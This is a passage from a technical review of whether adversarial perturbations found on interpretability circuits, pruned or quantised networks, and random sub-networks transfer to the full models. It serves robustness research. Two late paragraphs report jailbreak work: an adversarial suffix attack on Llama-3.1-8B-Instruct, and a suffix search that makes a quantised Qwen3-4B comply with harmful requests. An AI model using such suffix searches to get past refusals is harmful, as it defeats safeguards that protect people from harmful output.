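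That removal test is the closest the IOI work comes to an adversarial evaluation, although it searched over heads rather than inputs. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. When they picked the heads at random or removed a whole group at a time, the two differences stayed close. But when they used a greedy search to find the worst set of heads, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference.

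A search on the IOI circuit would still have to run the MLP blocks, which make up most of each layer. The circuit's 26 heads, counted only at the token positions where they matter, make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. But Wang and colleagues left every MLP block in place, and the model could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer.

### Disagreement on ordinary sentences

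In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from their full models. The IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the docstring circuit comes from a four-layer attention-only model. The docstring circuit completes a Python function's documentation by naming the next parameter. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with two digits that make a later year.

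To run a circuit, they replaced the signals on all connections outside it with the signals that the full model produces on another input, the replacement input. They then compared the two output distributions by their KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit assign to token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows large when q(t) is very low for a token with high p(t).

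For each task they drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 replacement inputs and tested all one million pairs. They also ran a milder version with matched pairs, which differ only in the details that the original researchers varied. For example, the two inputs in a matched IOI pair have the same place and object and differ only in the names.

| Task | Mean KL, free pairs | Maximum, free pairs | Mean KL, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
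|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Free pairing makes the test much harsher. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by arguing that the place and the object have no role in the published explanation of IOI, that the task doesn't require the overwritten information, and that the replacement inputs still follow the task's template. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to test the explanation. But someone building a surrogate chooses the replacement values once and can choose mild ones, so the matched columns better indicate how a surrogate would behave.

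Even with matched pairs, the circuit's output is far from the full model's in the worst cases. The IOI maximum is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. If the full model is nearly certain of the next token, a divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

The worst free pair for IOI has the clean input "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model continues with "Tiffany" and the circuit with "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, which led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso to suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The matched pairs partly support this, since eight of the ten worst involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. But the dataset has only eight objects, and in both lists all the remaining cases involve a basketball. The ten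 worst free pairs are also not ten separate failures, since four share one clean sentence and five share one replacement sentence.

For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst free pairs use the same replacement input, a function with a parameter named "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer is "file", although the clean input contains no such parameter. The replaced signals were supposed to carry nothing relevant to the task, but they determined the answer. Badly chosen replacement values in a surrogate could distort the search in the same way.

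The greater-than circuit did best. Even in its ten worst free pairs, its top answer matched the full model's. The divergence is highest when the clean year is late in the century and the replacement year ends in 01. Only five two-digit answers are correct after 1694 (95 to 99), but 98 are correct after 1601. If the full model spread its probability evenly over the five and the circuit did the same over the 98, the divergence would be log(98/5), or about 3.0, even though the circuit's likely answers would include all of the full model's.

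These figures measure how much a circuit's output differs from the full model's, not whether perturbations found on the circuit transfer to the full model. A circuit whose logit difference was always exactly half the full model's could show a large divergence and still be a perfect surrogate, because uniform scaling doesn't affect the search. A circuit could also match the full model on a clean input and be a poor surrogate, because the two can still have very different gradients there. The high divergences are therefore a reason to doubt that circuits are good surrogates, but they don't show that a search on one would fail.

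They also come from sampled sentences, and an optimised search could find worse ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive how many samples are enough to bound a given percentile of the divergence. With 1,049 independent samples, for example, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. (Their million pairs reuse the same 2,000 inputs, so they count the pairs as only 1,000 samples.) The bound is useful for random inputs, but it doesn't limit the divergence on the remaining 1% of inputs, where an adversarial search may well end up.

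### When the relevant circuit changes during the search

Replacing tokens can turn one version of a task into another, and the full model may then rely on different components. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studied this in Gemma-2-2b, a language model with two billion parameters, on the addition of two numbers. Sun divided the task into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun estimated how much removing each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections changes its performance, then compared the resulting rankings across subtasks.

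The 64 subtasks fell into about five clusters when the threshold for linking two subtasks was a rank correlation of 0.6. One cluster contained sums of equally long numbers, and another contained sums in which the first number is longer. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 joined into a single cluster, so the subtasks seem to share some important components. But a surrogate that keeps only the top connections for one cluster could miss connections that matter in another. This is mainly a problem for searches over text, where adding one digit can change the subtask, whereas a small perturbation of a hidden state may never do so.

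Sun also notes that the circuit a researcher finds can depend strongly on the performance measure and on how much performance loss the researcher allows. Two people who localise the same behaviour may therefore find different surrogates.

### Attacks that involve a circuit

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design an attack on the full model by hand. Since the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, they wrote passages in which both names occur twice, for example by inserting "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk. On these passages, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors.

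These passages show that knowledge of a circuit can lead to inputs that fool the full model. They don't test the circuit as a surrogate for the model, because nobody optimised anything on it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the passages could have been found without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand why the passages work. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis of ordinary IOI sentences doesn't cover.

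In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 conference paper, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo combined a circuit with an automatic search. The task was to predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym, such as the "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". They replaced the activations of one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small and identified the three heads that most affected the third letter. These heads appear to attend to the third word and copy its initial.

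The search ran on the full model, not on the circuit. It treated the third word as a vector of real numbers. At each step it found the nearest actual word, computed the loss gradient for that word, and used it to update the vector. The candidates were single-token nouns. Because the search could replace the whole word, it produced ordinary acronyms that the model gets wrong, rather than small changes to acronyms it gets right.

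García-Carrasco and colleagues report that, among the 1,000 examples they collected, words beginning with A were overrepresented by a factor of about six and words beginning with S by about three. They then used the circuit to locate the weakness by calculating how much each head's output directly raises or lowers the score of the correct letter. All three heads in the circuit lowered that score on the examples with A. Head 10.10 had the largest effect and favoured the letter Q. The results for S were similar.

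This result is mildly encouraging for using circuits as surrogates for the full model. If the heads that cause an error belong to the circuit, a search on the circuit might find the same error. But the calculation covers only what each head writes directly to the output, and other parts of the model may contribute to the error or partly correct it. One could test this by running the same 1,000 examples through the three-head circuit alone and counting how many it also gets wrong.

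A full test of transfer on the IOI circuit would also be feasible. One would run PGD on the circuit to perturb the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), apply the result to GPT-2 small, and compare the fall in logit difference with the fall from a search of the same size run directly on GPT-2 small. Adding tokens would be more awkward because Wang and colleagues computed the average outputs separately for each sentence template, to keep the grammar of each position constant, and those averages no longer fit once the tokens have shifted.

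### Backup heads

A search on a circuit can also give misleading results because the full model compensates for damage in ways the circuit doesn't. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues found it when they removed all the name mover heads to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added the eight with the largest effect after the removal to the circuit and named them backup name mover heads. They suspect that the behaviour comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any single part.

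Backup heads contribute little on ordinary inputs, so localisation can easily miss them, just as the pruning score of He and colleagues can discard barely active neurons. Suppose a surrogate lacks the backup heads and the search finds a perturbation that silences the name movers. The attack would look highly successful on the surrogate, but the full model would lose only about 5% of its logit difference if the backups responded as they did when the name movers were removed.

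Self-repair can distort the surrogate in another way. Removing components to build the surrogate may activate backups among those that remain. The search would then attack heads that the full model hardly uses.

Wang and colleagues observed the compensation after removing heads, not after changing the input, so it is uncertain how often either problem would occur in practice. An adversarial input may disrupt the backups together with the heads they replace, since four of the eight backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers and presumably depend on similar signals from earlier layers. When both names occurred twice, the full model failed 23.4% of the time even with all its backups available. Backups may therefore offer little protection against attacks that corrupt the information before it reaches the name movers.

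### Interference from features outside the circuit

Superposition could cause a different kind of failure. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent different features can't all be at right angles, so a change in one feature slightly alters the values that later layers read for others. Each such effect, called interference, is usually too small to matter on its own, but an attacker can make many of them add up.

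Suppose a circuit depends on one input feature, whose gradient in the full model is 1. Another 100 features have no role in the behaviour, but each interferes with it slightly and has a gradient of 0.1. The surrogate holds everything outside the circuit constant, so its gradient for those 100 features is zero. Under a max-norm limit of ε, a step computed on the full model changes all 101 features and raises the loss by ε(1 + 100 × 0.1) = 11ε. A step computed on the surrogate changes only the first feature and raises the loss by ε, about 9% of the achievable increase.

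The same surrogate does much better under an L2 limit. The full gradient has length √(1 + 100 × 0.01) = √2, so the cosine between the two gradients is 1/√2. A step along the surrogate's gradient therefore keeps about 71% of the first-order effect of an equally long step along the full gradient. If interference is the main reason that attacks on a circuit transfer poorly, max-norm attacks should lose much more of their effect in transfer than L2 attacks.

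None of the circuit studies above measured interference, so its effect on transfer from a circuit is inferred. The failures in romantic contexts are consistent with interference, but they could equally come from components that have a real role in the task and that the circuit's discoverers missed. Restoring the missing components one at a time could distinguish the two explanations. If a few components accounted for most of the lost gradient, the circuit would simply be incomplete. With interference, the loss would probably be spread over very many components, and restoring them would eventually mean running most of the full model.

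### Circuits with guarantees over a region

If a circuit agrees closely with the full model at every point that a search can reach, transfer follows regardless of backups or interference. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a method for finding circuits with this property. They require that

‖circuit(z) − full(z)‖ ≤ τ for every z in the region

where both functions return logits, τ is a chosen tolerance, and the region consists of all inputs within a distance ε of a given set of examples. This is the same kind of region in which PGD searches.

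Suppose that no logit differs by more than τ between the circuit and the full model. If a perturbation raises a wrong label's logit above the correct label's by a margin m in the circuit, the margin in the full model is at least m − 2τ, because each of the two logits can differ by up to τ. With τ = 0.5 and m = 1.5, the full model's margin is at least 0.5, so it also makes the error.

A similar argument applies to the loss. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, changes by at most 2τ when every logit changes by at most τ. Let δ_c be the perturbation that maximises the circuit's loss and δ_f the one that maximises the full model's. Then

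L_full(δ_c) ≥ L_circuit(δ_c) − 2τ ≥ L_circuit(δ_f) − 2τ ≥ L_full(δ_f) − 4τ

The first and last steps use the tolerance, and the middle step holds because no perturbation gives the circuit a higher loss than δ_c. The circuit's best perturbation is therefore at most 4τ worse on the full model than the full model's own best perturbation. If PGD doesn't reach the circuit's maximum, the shortfall adds to the 4τ. The guarantee is useful only if τ is small compared with the effect of a successful attack.

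Hadad and colleagues start from the full network and remove one component at a time. After each removal, a verifier (a program that proves properties of neural networks) checks whether the difference is still within the tolerance throughout the region. If so, the component stays out. For comparison, they ran the same procedure checking only sampled inputs. The table gives the average number of components per circuit and the share of cases in which the sampled circuits met the standard over the whole region. The certified circuits met it in every case.

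| Dataset | Components, sampled check | Standard met, sampled check | Components, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

The sampled circuits failed in most cases, but the certified ones were only slightly larger. On the traffic signs, adding less than one component on average raised the success rate from 27.6% to 100%. In these networks, circuits fail to hold up across a region more because of how researchers select components than because a much larger circuit is needed.

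A second kind of certificate covers the replacement values, requiring agreement for every set of values that the removed components could take on inputs in the region. Circuits found with zeros or averages as replacements met this standard in 33% to 63% of cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the same kind of sensitivity by sampling, pairing clean and replacement inputs freely. This certificate doesn't guarantee transfer by itself, because the input being evaluated stays fixed, but it would rule out failures like the one with the "file" parameter.

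Hadad and colleagues also show that a larger circuit isn't always more faithful. They give a toy network that takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six units by XOR, which returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The full network always outputs x₂. The first unit carries x₂, so it matches the full network on its own. The second carries x₁, and adding it makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1. The third also carries x₁, so adding it cancels the second and corrects the output. In a real model, keeping more neurons or heads could likewise make a surrogate worse if one component is included without another that normally cancels it.

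These results come from small image classifiers, the standard test cases for verifiers. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters (units that detect one local pattern across an image) for the other datasets. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, so no comparable guarantee exists for the IOI circuit or for He and colleagues' pruned language models.

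Certification is also unlikely to save computation. The verifier has to analyse the circuit and the full model together, as a single network with a shared input. Certifying one circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, while the sampled check took less than a second. A verifier that can handle the joined network can also analyse the full model alone, and try to prove directly that no adversarial perturbation exists in the region. Certification could save computation only if many searches reused the same certificate on an unchanged model, which rules out adversarial training because training changes the model.

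## Pruned and quantised image classifiers

Without a certificate, the only way to find out whether a perturbation made on a smaller network transfers to the full model is to test it on the full model. Researchers have done this most often with compressed image classifiers. Compression turns a trained network into one that needs less memory or computation, so it produces pairs of networks in which one derives from the other.

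The studies use three kinds of compression. Fine-grained pruning sets individual weights to zero. Filter pruning removes whole convolutional filters. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits, and often rounds the activations as well. Researchers usually retrain the network afterwards to recover lost accuracy, but He and colleagues pruned their language models without retraining. Retraining could help transfer, because it brings the smaller network's outputs back towards the full model's, or hurt it, because it moves the remaining weights away from their values in the full model.

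A compressed network is a useful surrogate if perturbations computed on it fool the full model. Many papers measure only transfer in the opposite direction, from full to compressed, because their threat model is an attacker who downloads a public model and uses it to attack the compressed version in a commercial device. Transfer in one direction doesn't guarantee transfer in the other, as the unequal fooling rates between VGG13 and DenseNet121 showed.

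### Two small networks tested in both directions

In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018) measured how well adversarial perturbations transfer from pruned and quantised classifiers to the full models. One full model was LeNet5, which has 431,000 parameters and classifies handwritten digits with 99.36% accuracy. The other was CifarNet, which has 1.3 million parameters and classifies small photographs with 85.93% accuracy. They applied fine-grained pruning at many densities and quantised weights and activations to various precisions down to 4 bits. They then retrained each compressed LeNet5 for 350 epochs (passes through the training data) and each compressed CifarNet for 300, about as long as it takes to train such a network from scratch.

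The experiments used three attacks. Two apply the fast gradient method repeatedly, one with the sign of the gradient and one with the gradient itself. The third, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change to the image that moves it across the nearest decision boundary.

Perturbations from moderately pruned networks worked well on the full model. Those from the sparsest networks did not, but these networks had also lost much of their accuracy. In the paper's conclusion, attacks from heavily pruned models are instead described as effective on the full model, but the results section is more specific and probably the one to trust. Perturbations made on the full model were slightly less effective on networks pruned to just before the point where accuracy falls.

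Zhao and colleagues suggest that pruning removes weights with little influence and so smooths the loss, leaving gradients that point towards weaknesses the full model shares. This resembles He and colleagues' explanation of their EnronSpam result, and it fits the finding that perturbations transfer better from surrogates with flatter losses. But neither group measured how smooth the loss was in its pruned networks.

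As a control, Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of uncompressed networks of the same design from different random weights. Only 7% of DeepFool's perturbations transferred between the LeNet5 pair, and 60% between the CifarNet pair. The good transfer from moderately pruned networks may therefore depend on the origin they share with the full model, which suggests that a pruned network stays close to its parent even through 300 epochs of retraining. The experiment doesn't show whether retraining helped, because the pruned networks in the comparison had all been retrained.

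Quantisation above 8 bits made little difference to transfer in either direction. At 4 bits transfer became somewhat worse, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to clipping. Their 4-bit format has one bit for the integer part and three for the fraction, so it cuts all large values to the same maximum. If weights of 1.5 and 4 both become about 1, the surrogate loses the difference in their importance, and the search uses its limited perturbation less effectively.

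These networks are tiny by current standards. The perturbations may also have been fairly large, because the paper describes the sign attack's limit of 0.02 as applying to each of its 12 steps, not to their total.

### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single δ that an attacker adds to every image. In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) computed such perturbations on ten versions of ResNet-18 and tested each perturbation on the other nine versions. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN (images of house numbers) and let each pixel change by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They measured the share of all images that the model misclassified under the perturbation, including images it also misclassified without it.

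How well the perturbations transferred to the full model depended on the pruning method. Post-training pruning removed the 30% of units with the lowest average activation in one block of the trained full model's layers, then fine-tuned the remaining network. Perturbations from these networks harmed the full model as much as perturbations computed on the full model. Soft filter pruning works during training. After each epoch it sets the weakest filters to zero, here 10% per layer, but lets them recover in the next epoch, and it removes them permanently only at the end. Perturbations from the soft-pruned network were about half as harmful to the full model.

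Matachana and colleagues conclude that pruning during training changes the features a network learns. This is plausible, but the soft-pruned network was apparently also trained separately, while the versions compressed after training inherited the full model's weights. Separate training alone could explain the weaker transfer, as in the LeNet5 control. A comparison with a second uncompressed ResNet-18, trained from different random weights, would have distinguished the two explanations.

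The SVHN results suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate. The full model scored 97.26% on clean images. A soft-pruned network that was also trained on partly covered images scored 97.11%, but its perturbations had little effect on other networks. The post-training versions scored only about 94%, but their perturbations transferred well. Two networks can give almost the same answers on ordinary images while using different features, and a perturbation aimed at one set of features may not affect the other.

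The pruning score of He and colleagues tends to discard neurons that are barely active. Matachana and colleagues infer from the success of post-training pruning that universal perturbations work through combinations of neurons that are often active on ordinary images, rather than by activating the barely active ones. Perturbations computed for a single image may work differently, because a neuron that is inactive on average can still be easy to activate on a particular image.

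### From the full model to pruned ones

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested larger classifiers, but only for transfer from the full model to pruned ones. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters in four networks, fine-tuned after each pruning step, and ran seven attacks on the unpruned versions. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 images that PGD had altered to fool the full model. These results are for pruning that removes the filters with the smallest L2 norm.

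| Network | Full model | 10% pruned | 30% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 7.4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| ResNet50 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| VGG19 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The pruned networks were as vulnerable as the full ones, with two exceptions under a different pruning rule. At 10% pruning, MobileNet and DenseNet121 had about 18% accuracy under attack. Both fell to 7% or less at 20% pruning, so the exceptions probably reflect those particular fine-tuning runs.

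Perturbations still transferred here with half the filters removed, whereas in experiments by He and colleagues, pruning half the MLP neurons in a language model removed most of the protection. Retraining is one obvious difference between the studies, but they also differ in the direction of transfer, the type of network and the measure of success. Removing half the filters made the image classifiers only about 9% to 15% faster on an ordinary processor, by the paper's timings.

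Someone attacking a fixed model could retrain one surrogate and use it for many searches. In adversarial training, the full model keeps changing, so the surrogate would need repeated retraining, and even a short fine-tuning run could take as much compute as searching on the smaller network saves.

### Pruning that stops transfer

O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, tried to choose weights so that the full model's attacks would stop working on the pruned one. They attacked the full model with ten steps of PGD and computed a score for every weight θ:

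score(θ) = −Σ ∂L(x_adv)/∂θ

Here x_adv is an adversarial image and the sum runs over the training set. The method removes the weights with the lowest scores, those with the largest positive gradients, then fine-tunes the pruned network for 40 epochs. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues applied it to four image classifiers, keeping between 1/2 and 1/32 of the weights. They compared it with pruning by weight size, by gradient on clean images, and at random.

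Ranking the weights of all layers together produced networks that classified adversarial images made on the full model almost as accurately as clean ones, at every level of compression. The same attacks transferred reasonably well to conventionally pruned networks at low compression. Greedy pruning reduced clean accuracy only slightly more than conventional pruning did. But PGD run directly on the greedily pruned networks still fooled them, so the pruning had changed their weaknesses without removing them.

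Sub-networks of the same size, cut from the same parent and fine-tuned the same way, can differ greatly in which perturbations fool them. He and colleagues found a similar dependence when they changed only the rule for choosing neurons. The greedy networks would probably make poor surrogates, because low gradient agreement reduces transfer in both directions. However, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues did not test perturbations from the pruned networks on the full model.

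Their explanation is that the method removes the weights that contribute to misclassification, but the score doesn't quite measure that. Setting a weight θ to zero changes the loss by about −θ times its gradient, so removing a weight with a positive gradient lowers the loss only if the weight is also positive. The method removes weights of both signs. If θ is −0.5 and its gradient is 2, for example, removal raises the loss by about 1.

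Randomly pruned models also resisted transferred attacks well at low compression, but their accuracy soon collapsed as more weights were removed. Perhaps fine-tuning produces a substantially different classifier whenever pruning removes many important weights, whatever the rule. Greedy pruning removes many more large weights than pruning by clean gradients, which fits this explanation. The transfer test also used adversarial versions of images from the training set, which the method had used to compute its scores, so resistance may be lower on new images.

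Pruning can also remove the failure that a search on the pruned model is meant to find. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), an adversarial suffix attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.281 on the full model and 0.002 on a pruned version.

### How quantisation hides gradients

Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function. As Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking TinyML*, the gradient is zero on each step and undefined at each jump. Suppose a network rounds activations to multiples of 0.125. An activation of 0.30 rounds to 0.25, and so does 0.31, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. Raising the activation from 0.30 to 0.32 increases the rounded value by 0.125, more than six times the change in the activation itself.

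This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial perturbations but following its gradients doesn't find them. The usual sign is that perturbations computed on the network itself fool it less often than perturbations transferred from another network. A direct search that worked properly would do at least as well, because it could also have found the transferred perturbations. In Matachana and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, perturbations computed on the quantised networks fooled those networks on 54% to 63% of images, while perturbations from the full model or its post-training pruned versions fooled them on 67% or more. Perturbations from the quantised networks also had limited success on the full model. On SVHN, quantisation made little difference.

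Huckelberry and colleagues got around gradient masking in an 8-bit classifier by training a separate full-precision copy on its predictions. Perturbations made on the copy lowered the classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, a drop of 47.3 points, although the copy matched only about five in six of the classifier's predictions. The best attack using the quantised classifier's own confidence scores lowered accuracy by 19.7 points. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute the difference to masking, but one of these score-based attacks uses random search and needs no gradients, so masking may not fully explain it.

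How well a quantised surrogate works depends on whether its weights or its activations are rounded. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) traces severe gradient masking to rounded activations. Rounding the weights only changes the network's constants, so the output still varies smoothly with the input. The search can therefore use a network with rounded weights and unrounded activations, as Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) did in *Jagged Robustness*. They needed gradients for a 4-bit language model whose integer arithmetic doesn't provide them, so they converted the rounded weights back to the full model's 16-bit format. This gives usable gradients but saves no computation, because each pass takes about as much as a pass through the full model.

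Researchers disagree about how well perturbations transfer between precisions. The 2019 paper reports very poor transfer between full-precision and quantised networks, and *David and Goliath* (2024) finds generally poor transfer from 32-bit networks to 16-bit and 8-bit ones, whereas Zhao and colleagues saw little change above 8 bits. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, notes contradictory results across the field. The size of the perturbation may explain part of the disagreement. Rounding can erase a small change, like the one from 0.30 to 0.31, but a large one usually crosses several steps. Consistent with this, DeepFool, which makes the smallest perturbations of the three attacks in the 2018 study, was the least effective against quantised networks.

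The two papers that found poor transfer also suggest that rounding changes the direction of the gradient. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) measured gradient agreement by cosine and reports that perturbations made on a surrogate designed to account for quantisation transfer better to quantised targets than those made on a full-precision surrogate. This helps when the target is quantised, but not when the full model runs at full precision.

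### Current vision and language models

Hardly anyone seems to have repeated the compressed-to-full measurement on large current models. For transformer-based image classifiers, there are recent figures for transfer from full to compressed models. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, computed adversarial patches on 32-bit networks and applied them to quantised versions. A patch is a small, visible square whose pixels can change by any amount, so it is far cruder than the perturbations above.

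With 8-bit quantisation and no retraining, the success rate fell from 91.8% to 62.1% on Swin-S and from 93.6% to 64.8% on DeiT-B, both of which are transformers. Most of the effect survived, but the loss is larger than the near-constant results of Zhao and colleagues would suggest. The loss also varies between similar networks. On CIFAR-10, one patch attack lost 2 percentage points against an 8-bit ResNet-56 and 31 points against an 8-bit ResNet-20.

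Guesmi and colleagues also compared quantising a classifier after training with quantising it during training, using a 20-step PGD attack. At a perturbation size of 0.03, the full-precision classifier kept 3.2% accuracy, the one quantised after training kept 8.3%, and the one trained with quantisation kept 52.6%. They interpret this as evidence that training lets the network adapt to rounding. Gradient masking could produce the same pattern. Testing the classifier trained with quantisation on perturbations made against the full-precision one would show how much of the 52.6% reflects real robustness.

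Agnihotri and colleagues tested the opposite of transfer in a language model. They searched for a text suffix that would make a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B comply with harmful requests while the full model refused. On new requests, the copy already complied 8.2 percentage points more often than the full model without any suffix. The suffix widened the gap to 13.6 points, mostly because the full model refused more often. By a cruder measure, which only checks for typical refusal phrases, the gap reached 35 points. So a search could change how the two models began their replies much more easily than it could widen the difference in whether they complied.

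*Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) reports a clearer difference between compressed and uncompressed models. It studies vision-language models that save computation by discarding image tokens they rank as unimportant. Its perturbations alter the ranking so that the model keeps uninformative tokens. Under attack, the models retained about 86% of their performance on average with compression off, but performance fell severely with compression on. The attack works through a step that the uncompressed model doesn't have. A search on a compressed surrogate could exploit the same kind of weakness by accident, producing a perturbation that works on the surrogate but not on the full model.

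## Random sub-networks of one parent network

A trained network contains an enormous number of sub-networks. Switching off parts of the network at random produces one, without the retraining that most compressed classifiers go through. Experiments on these sub-networks seem to conflict. A perturbation made on one sub-network may fail on others from the same parent, but a perturbation made on many sub-networks in turn can transfer to unrelated models better than one made on the intact parent.

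### Robust scratch tickets

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) provide much of the evidence that perturbations transfer poorly between sub-networks of the same parent, in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*. They found that a network with random, untrained weights contains sub-networks that classify images well and resist attack, which they call robust scratch tickets. The weights are random, but finding which ones to keep takes a long search.

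The search gives every weight an adjustable score, and the network uses only the k weights with the highest scores. It solves

minimise over m the sum of max L(f(mask(m) ⊙ θ, x + δ), y)

Here θ holds the random weights and m their scores. The mask is 1 for the top k weights by score and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The maximum is over perturbations δ within a max-norm limit. This is adversarial training that adjusts the scores instead of the weights. For each batch, seven PGD steps find δ on the current sub-network, and then gradient descent updates the scores. The cut-off at k has no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats the mask as if it were the scores. This allows the scores of weights outside the current sub-network to rise enough for those weights to enter it.

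In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a ticket with 20% of the weights had accuracy within 2.5 percentage points of the adversarially trained full network's, on both clean and attacked images.

### Transfer between tickets

Fu and colleagues used 20 PGD steps to attack tickets of one density, then tested the altered images on tickets of other densities drawn from the same random weights. Tickets classified these images much more accurately than images made to attack them directly. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet18 tickets under perturbations from three other sources.

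| Source of the perturbations | 5% ticket | 10% ticket | 20% ticket | 40% ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network, ordinary training | 74.4 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| Complete network, adversarial training | 62.0 | 64.9 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| Ticket of equal density, different random weights | 64.8 | 65.6 | 68.2 | 67.8 |

A direct attack leaves the 20% ticket with about 48% accuracy, so all three sources are poor substitutes.

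Fu and colleagues turned this into a defence. They keep six tickets, with 5% to 30% of the weights, and pick one at random for each input. An attacker who also picks one at random matches the defence's choice one time in six. Accuracy under PGD was 63.9%, compared with 50.2% for the adversarially trained complete network, while clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.5%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of transfer between siblings. If accuracy is 48% when the attack was made on the sub-network being tested and x when it was made on a sibling, then (48 + 5x)/6 = 63.9, which gives x ≈ 67%. Accuracy is about the same for tickets with different random weights, so sharing a parent seems to help transfer very little, possibly because siblings have few weights in common. Two independent masks that each keep 10% of the weights would share only a tenth of the weights they keep.

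The choice of attack also matters. For CW-Inf, another max-norm attack, the same calculation gives 55% after a miss and roughly 47% after a direct hit. For Auto-Attack, a suite of several attacks, it gives 53% and roughly 45%. If all three tests followed the same protocol, PGD perturbations kept about a third of their effect on a sibling, while those from the other two attacks kept almost three-quarters. Some of the poor transfer may therefore be specific to PGD.

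Fu and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, which assume that the attacker knows all six tickets. Averaging the tickets' gradients at each PGD step reduced accuracy to 57.6%, and attacking their averaged prediction reduced it to 59.1%. Both figures are above the complete network's 50.2%, but Auto-Attack had reduced accuracy to 51.9% without adaptation. Fu and colleagues report no attack that combines the averaging with Auto-Attack, so the defence is probably weaker than the adaptive results suggest.

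The adversarial search may have reduced transfer. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks transfer less well between two PGD-trained networks than between two ordinarily trained ones. Sub-networks of an ordinary classifier, chosen without an adversarial objective, might share more weaknesses than these tickets.

### From siblings to the parent

Fu and colleagues do not report testing attacks made on a ticket against its parent network. For scratch tickets the test would show little, since the parent has random weights and classifies at close to chance. They also drew tickets from adversarially trained networks, where the parent is a working classifier, but did not report the test there either. Attacks transferred poorly between these tickets as well, and switching among seven of them raised accuracy under PGD to 65.1%.

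Perturbations that transfer poorly between siblings may transfer better to the parent. Suppose that each sibling's gradient is the parent's gradient g plus an error, that the errors are at right angles to g and to one another, and that each error has a squared length of 3 when g has length 1. Every sibling's gradient then has length 2 and a cosine of 1/2 with g. The cosine between two siblings' gradients is only 1/4, because they share only g. An L2 step computed on one sibling would therefore produce half of the largest loss increase possible on the parent for a step of that size, but only a quarter of the largest possible on another sibling.

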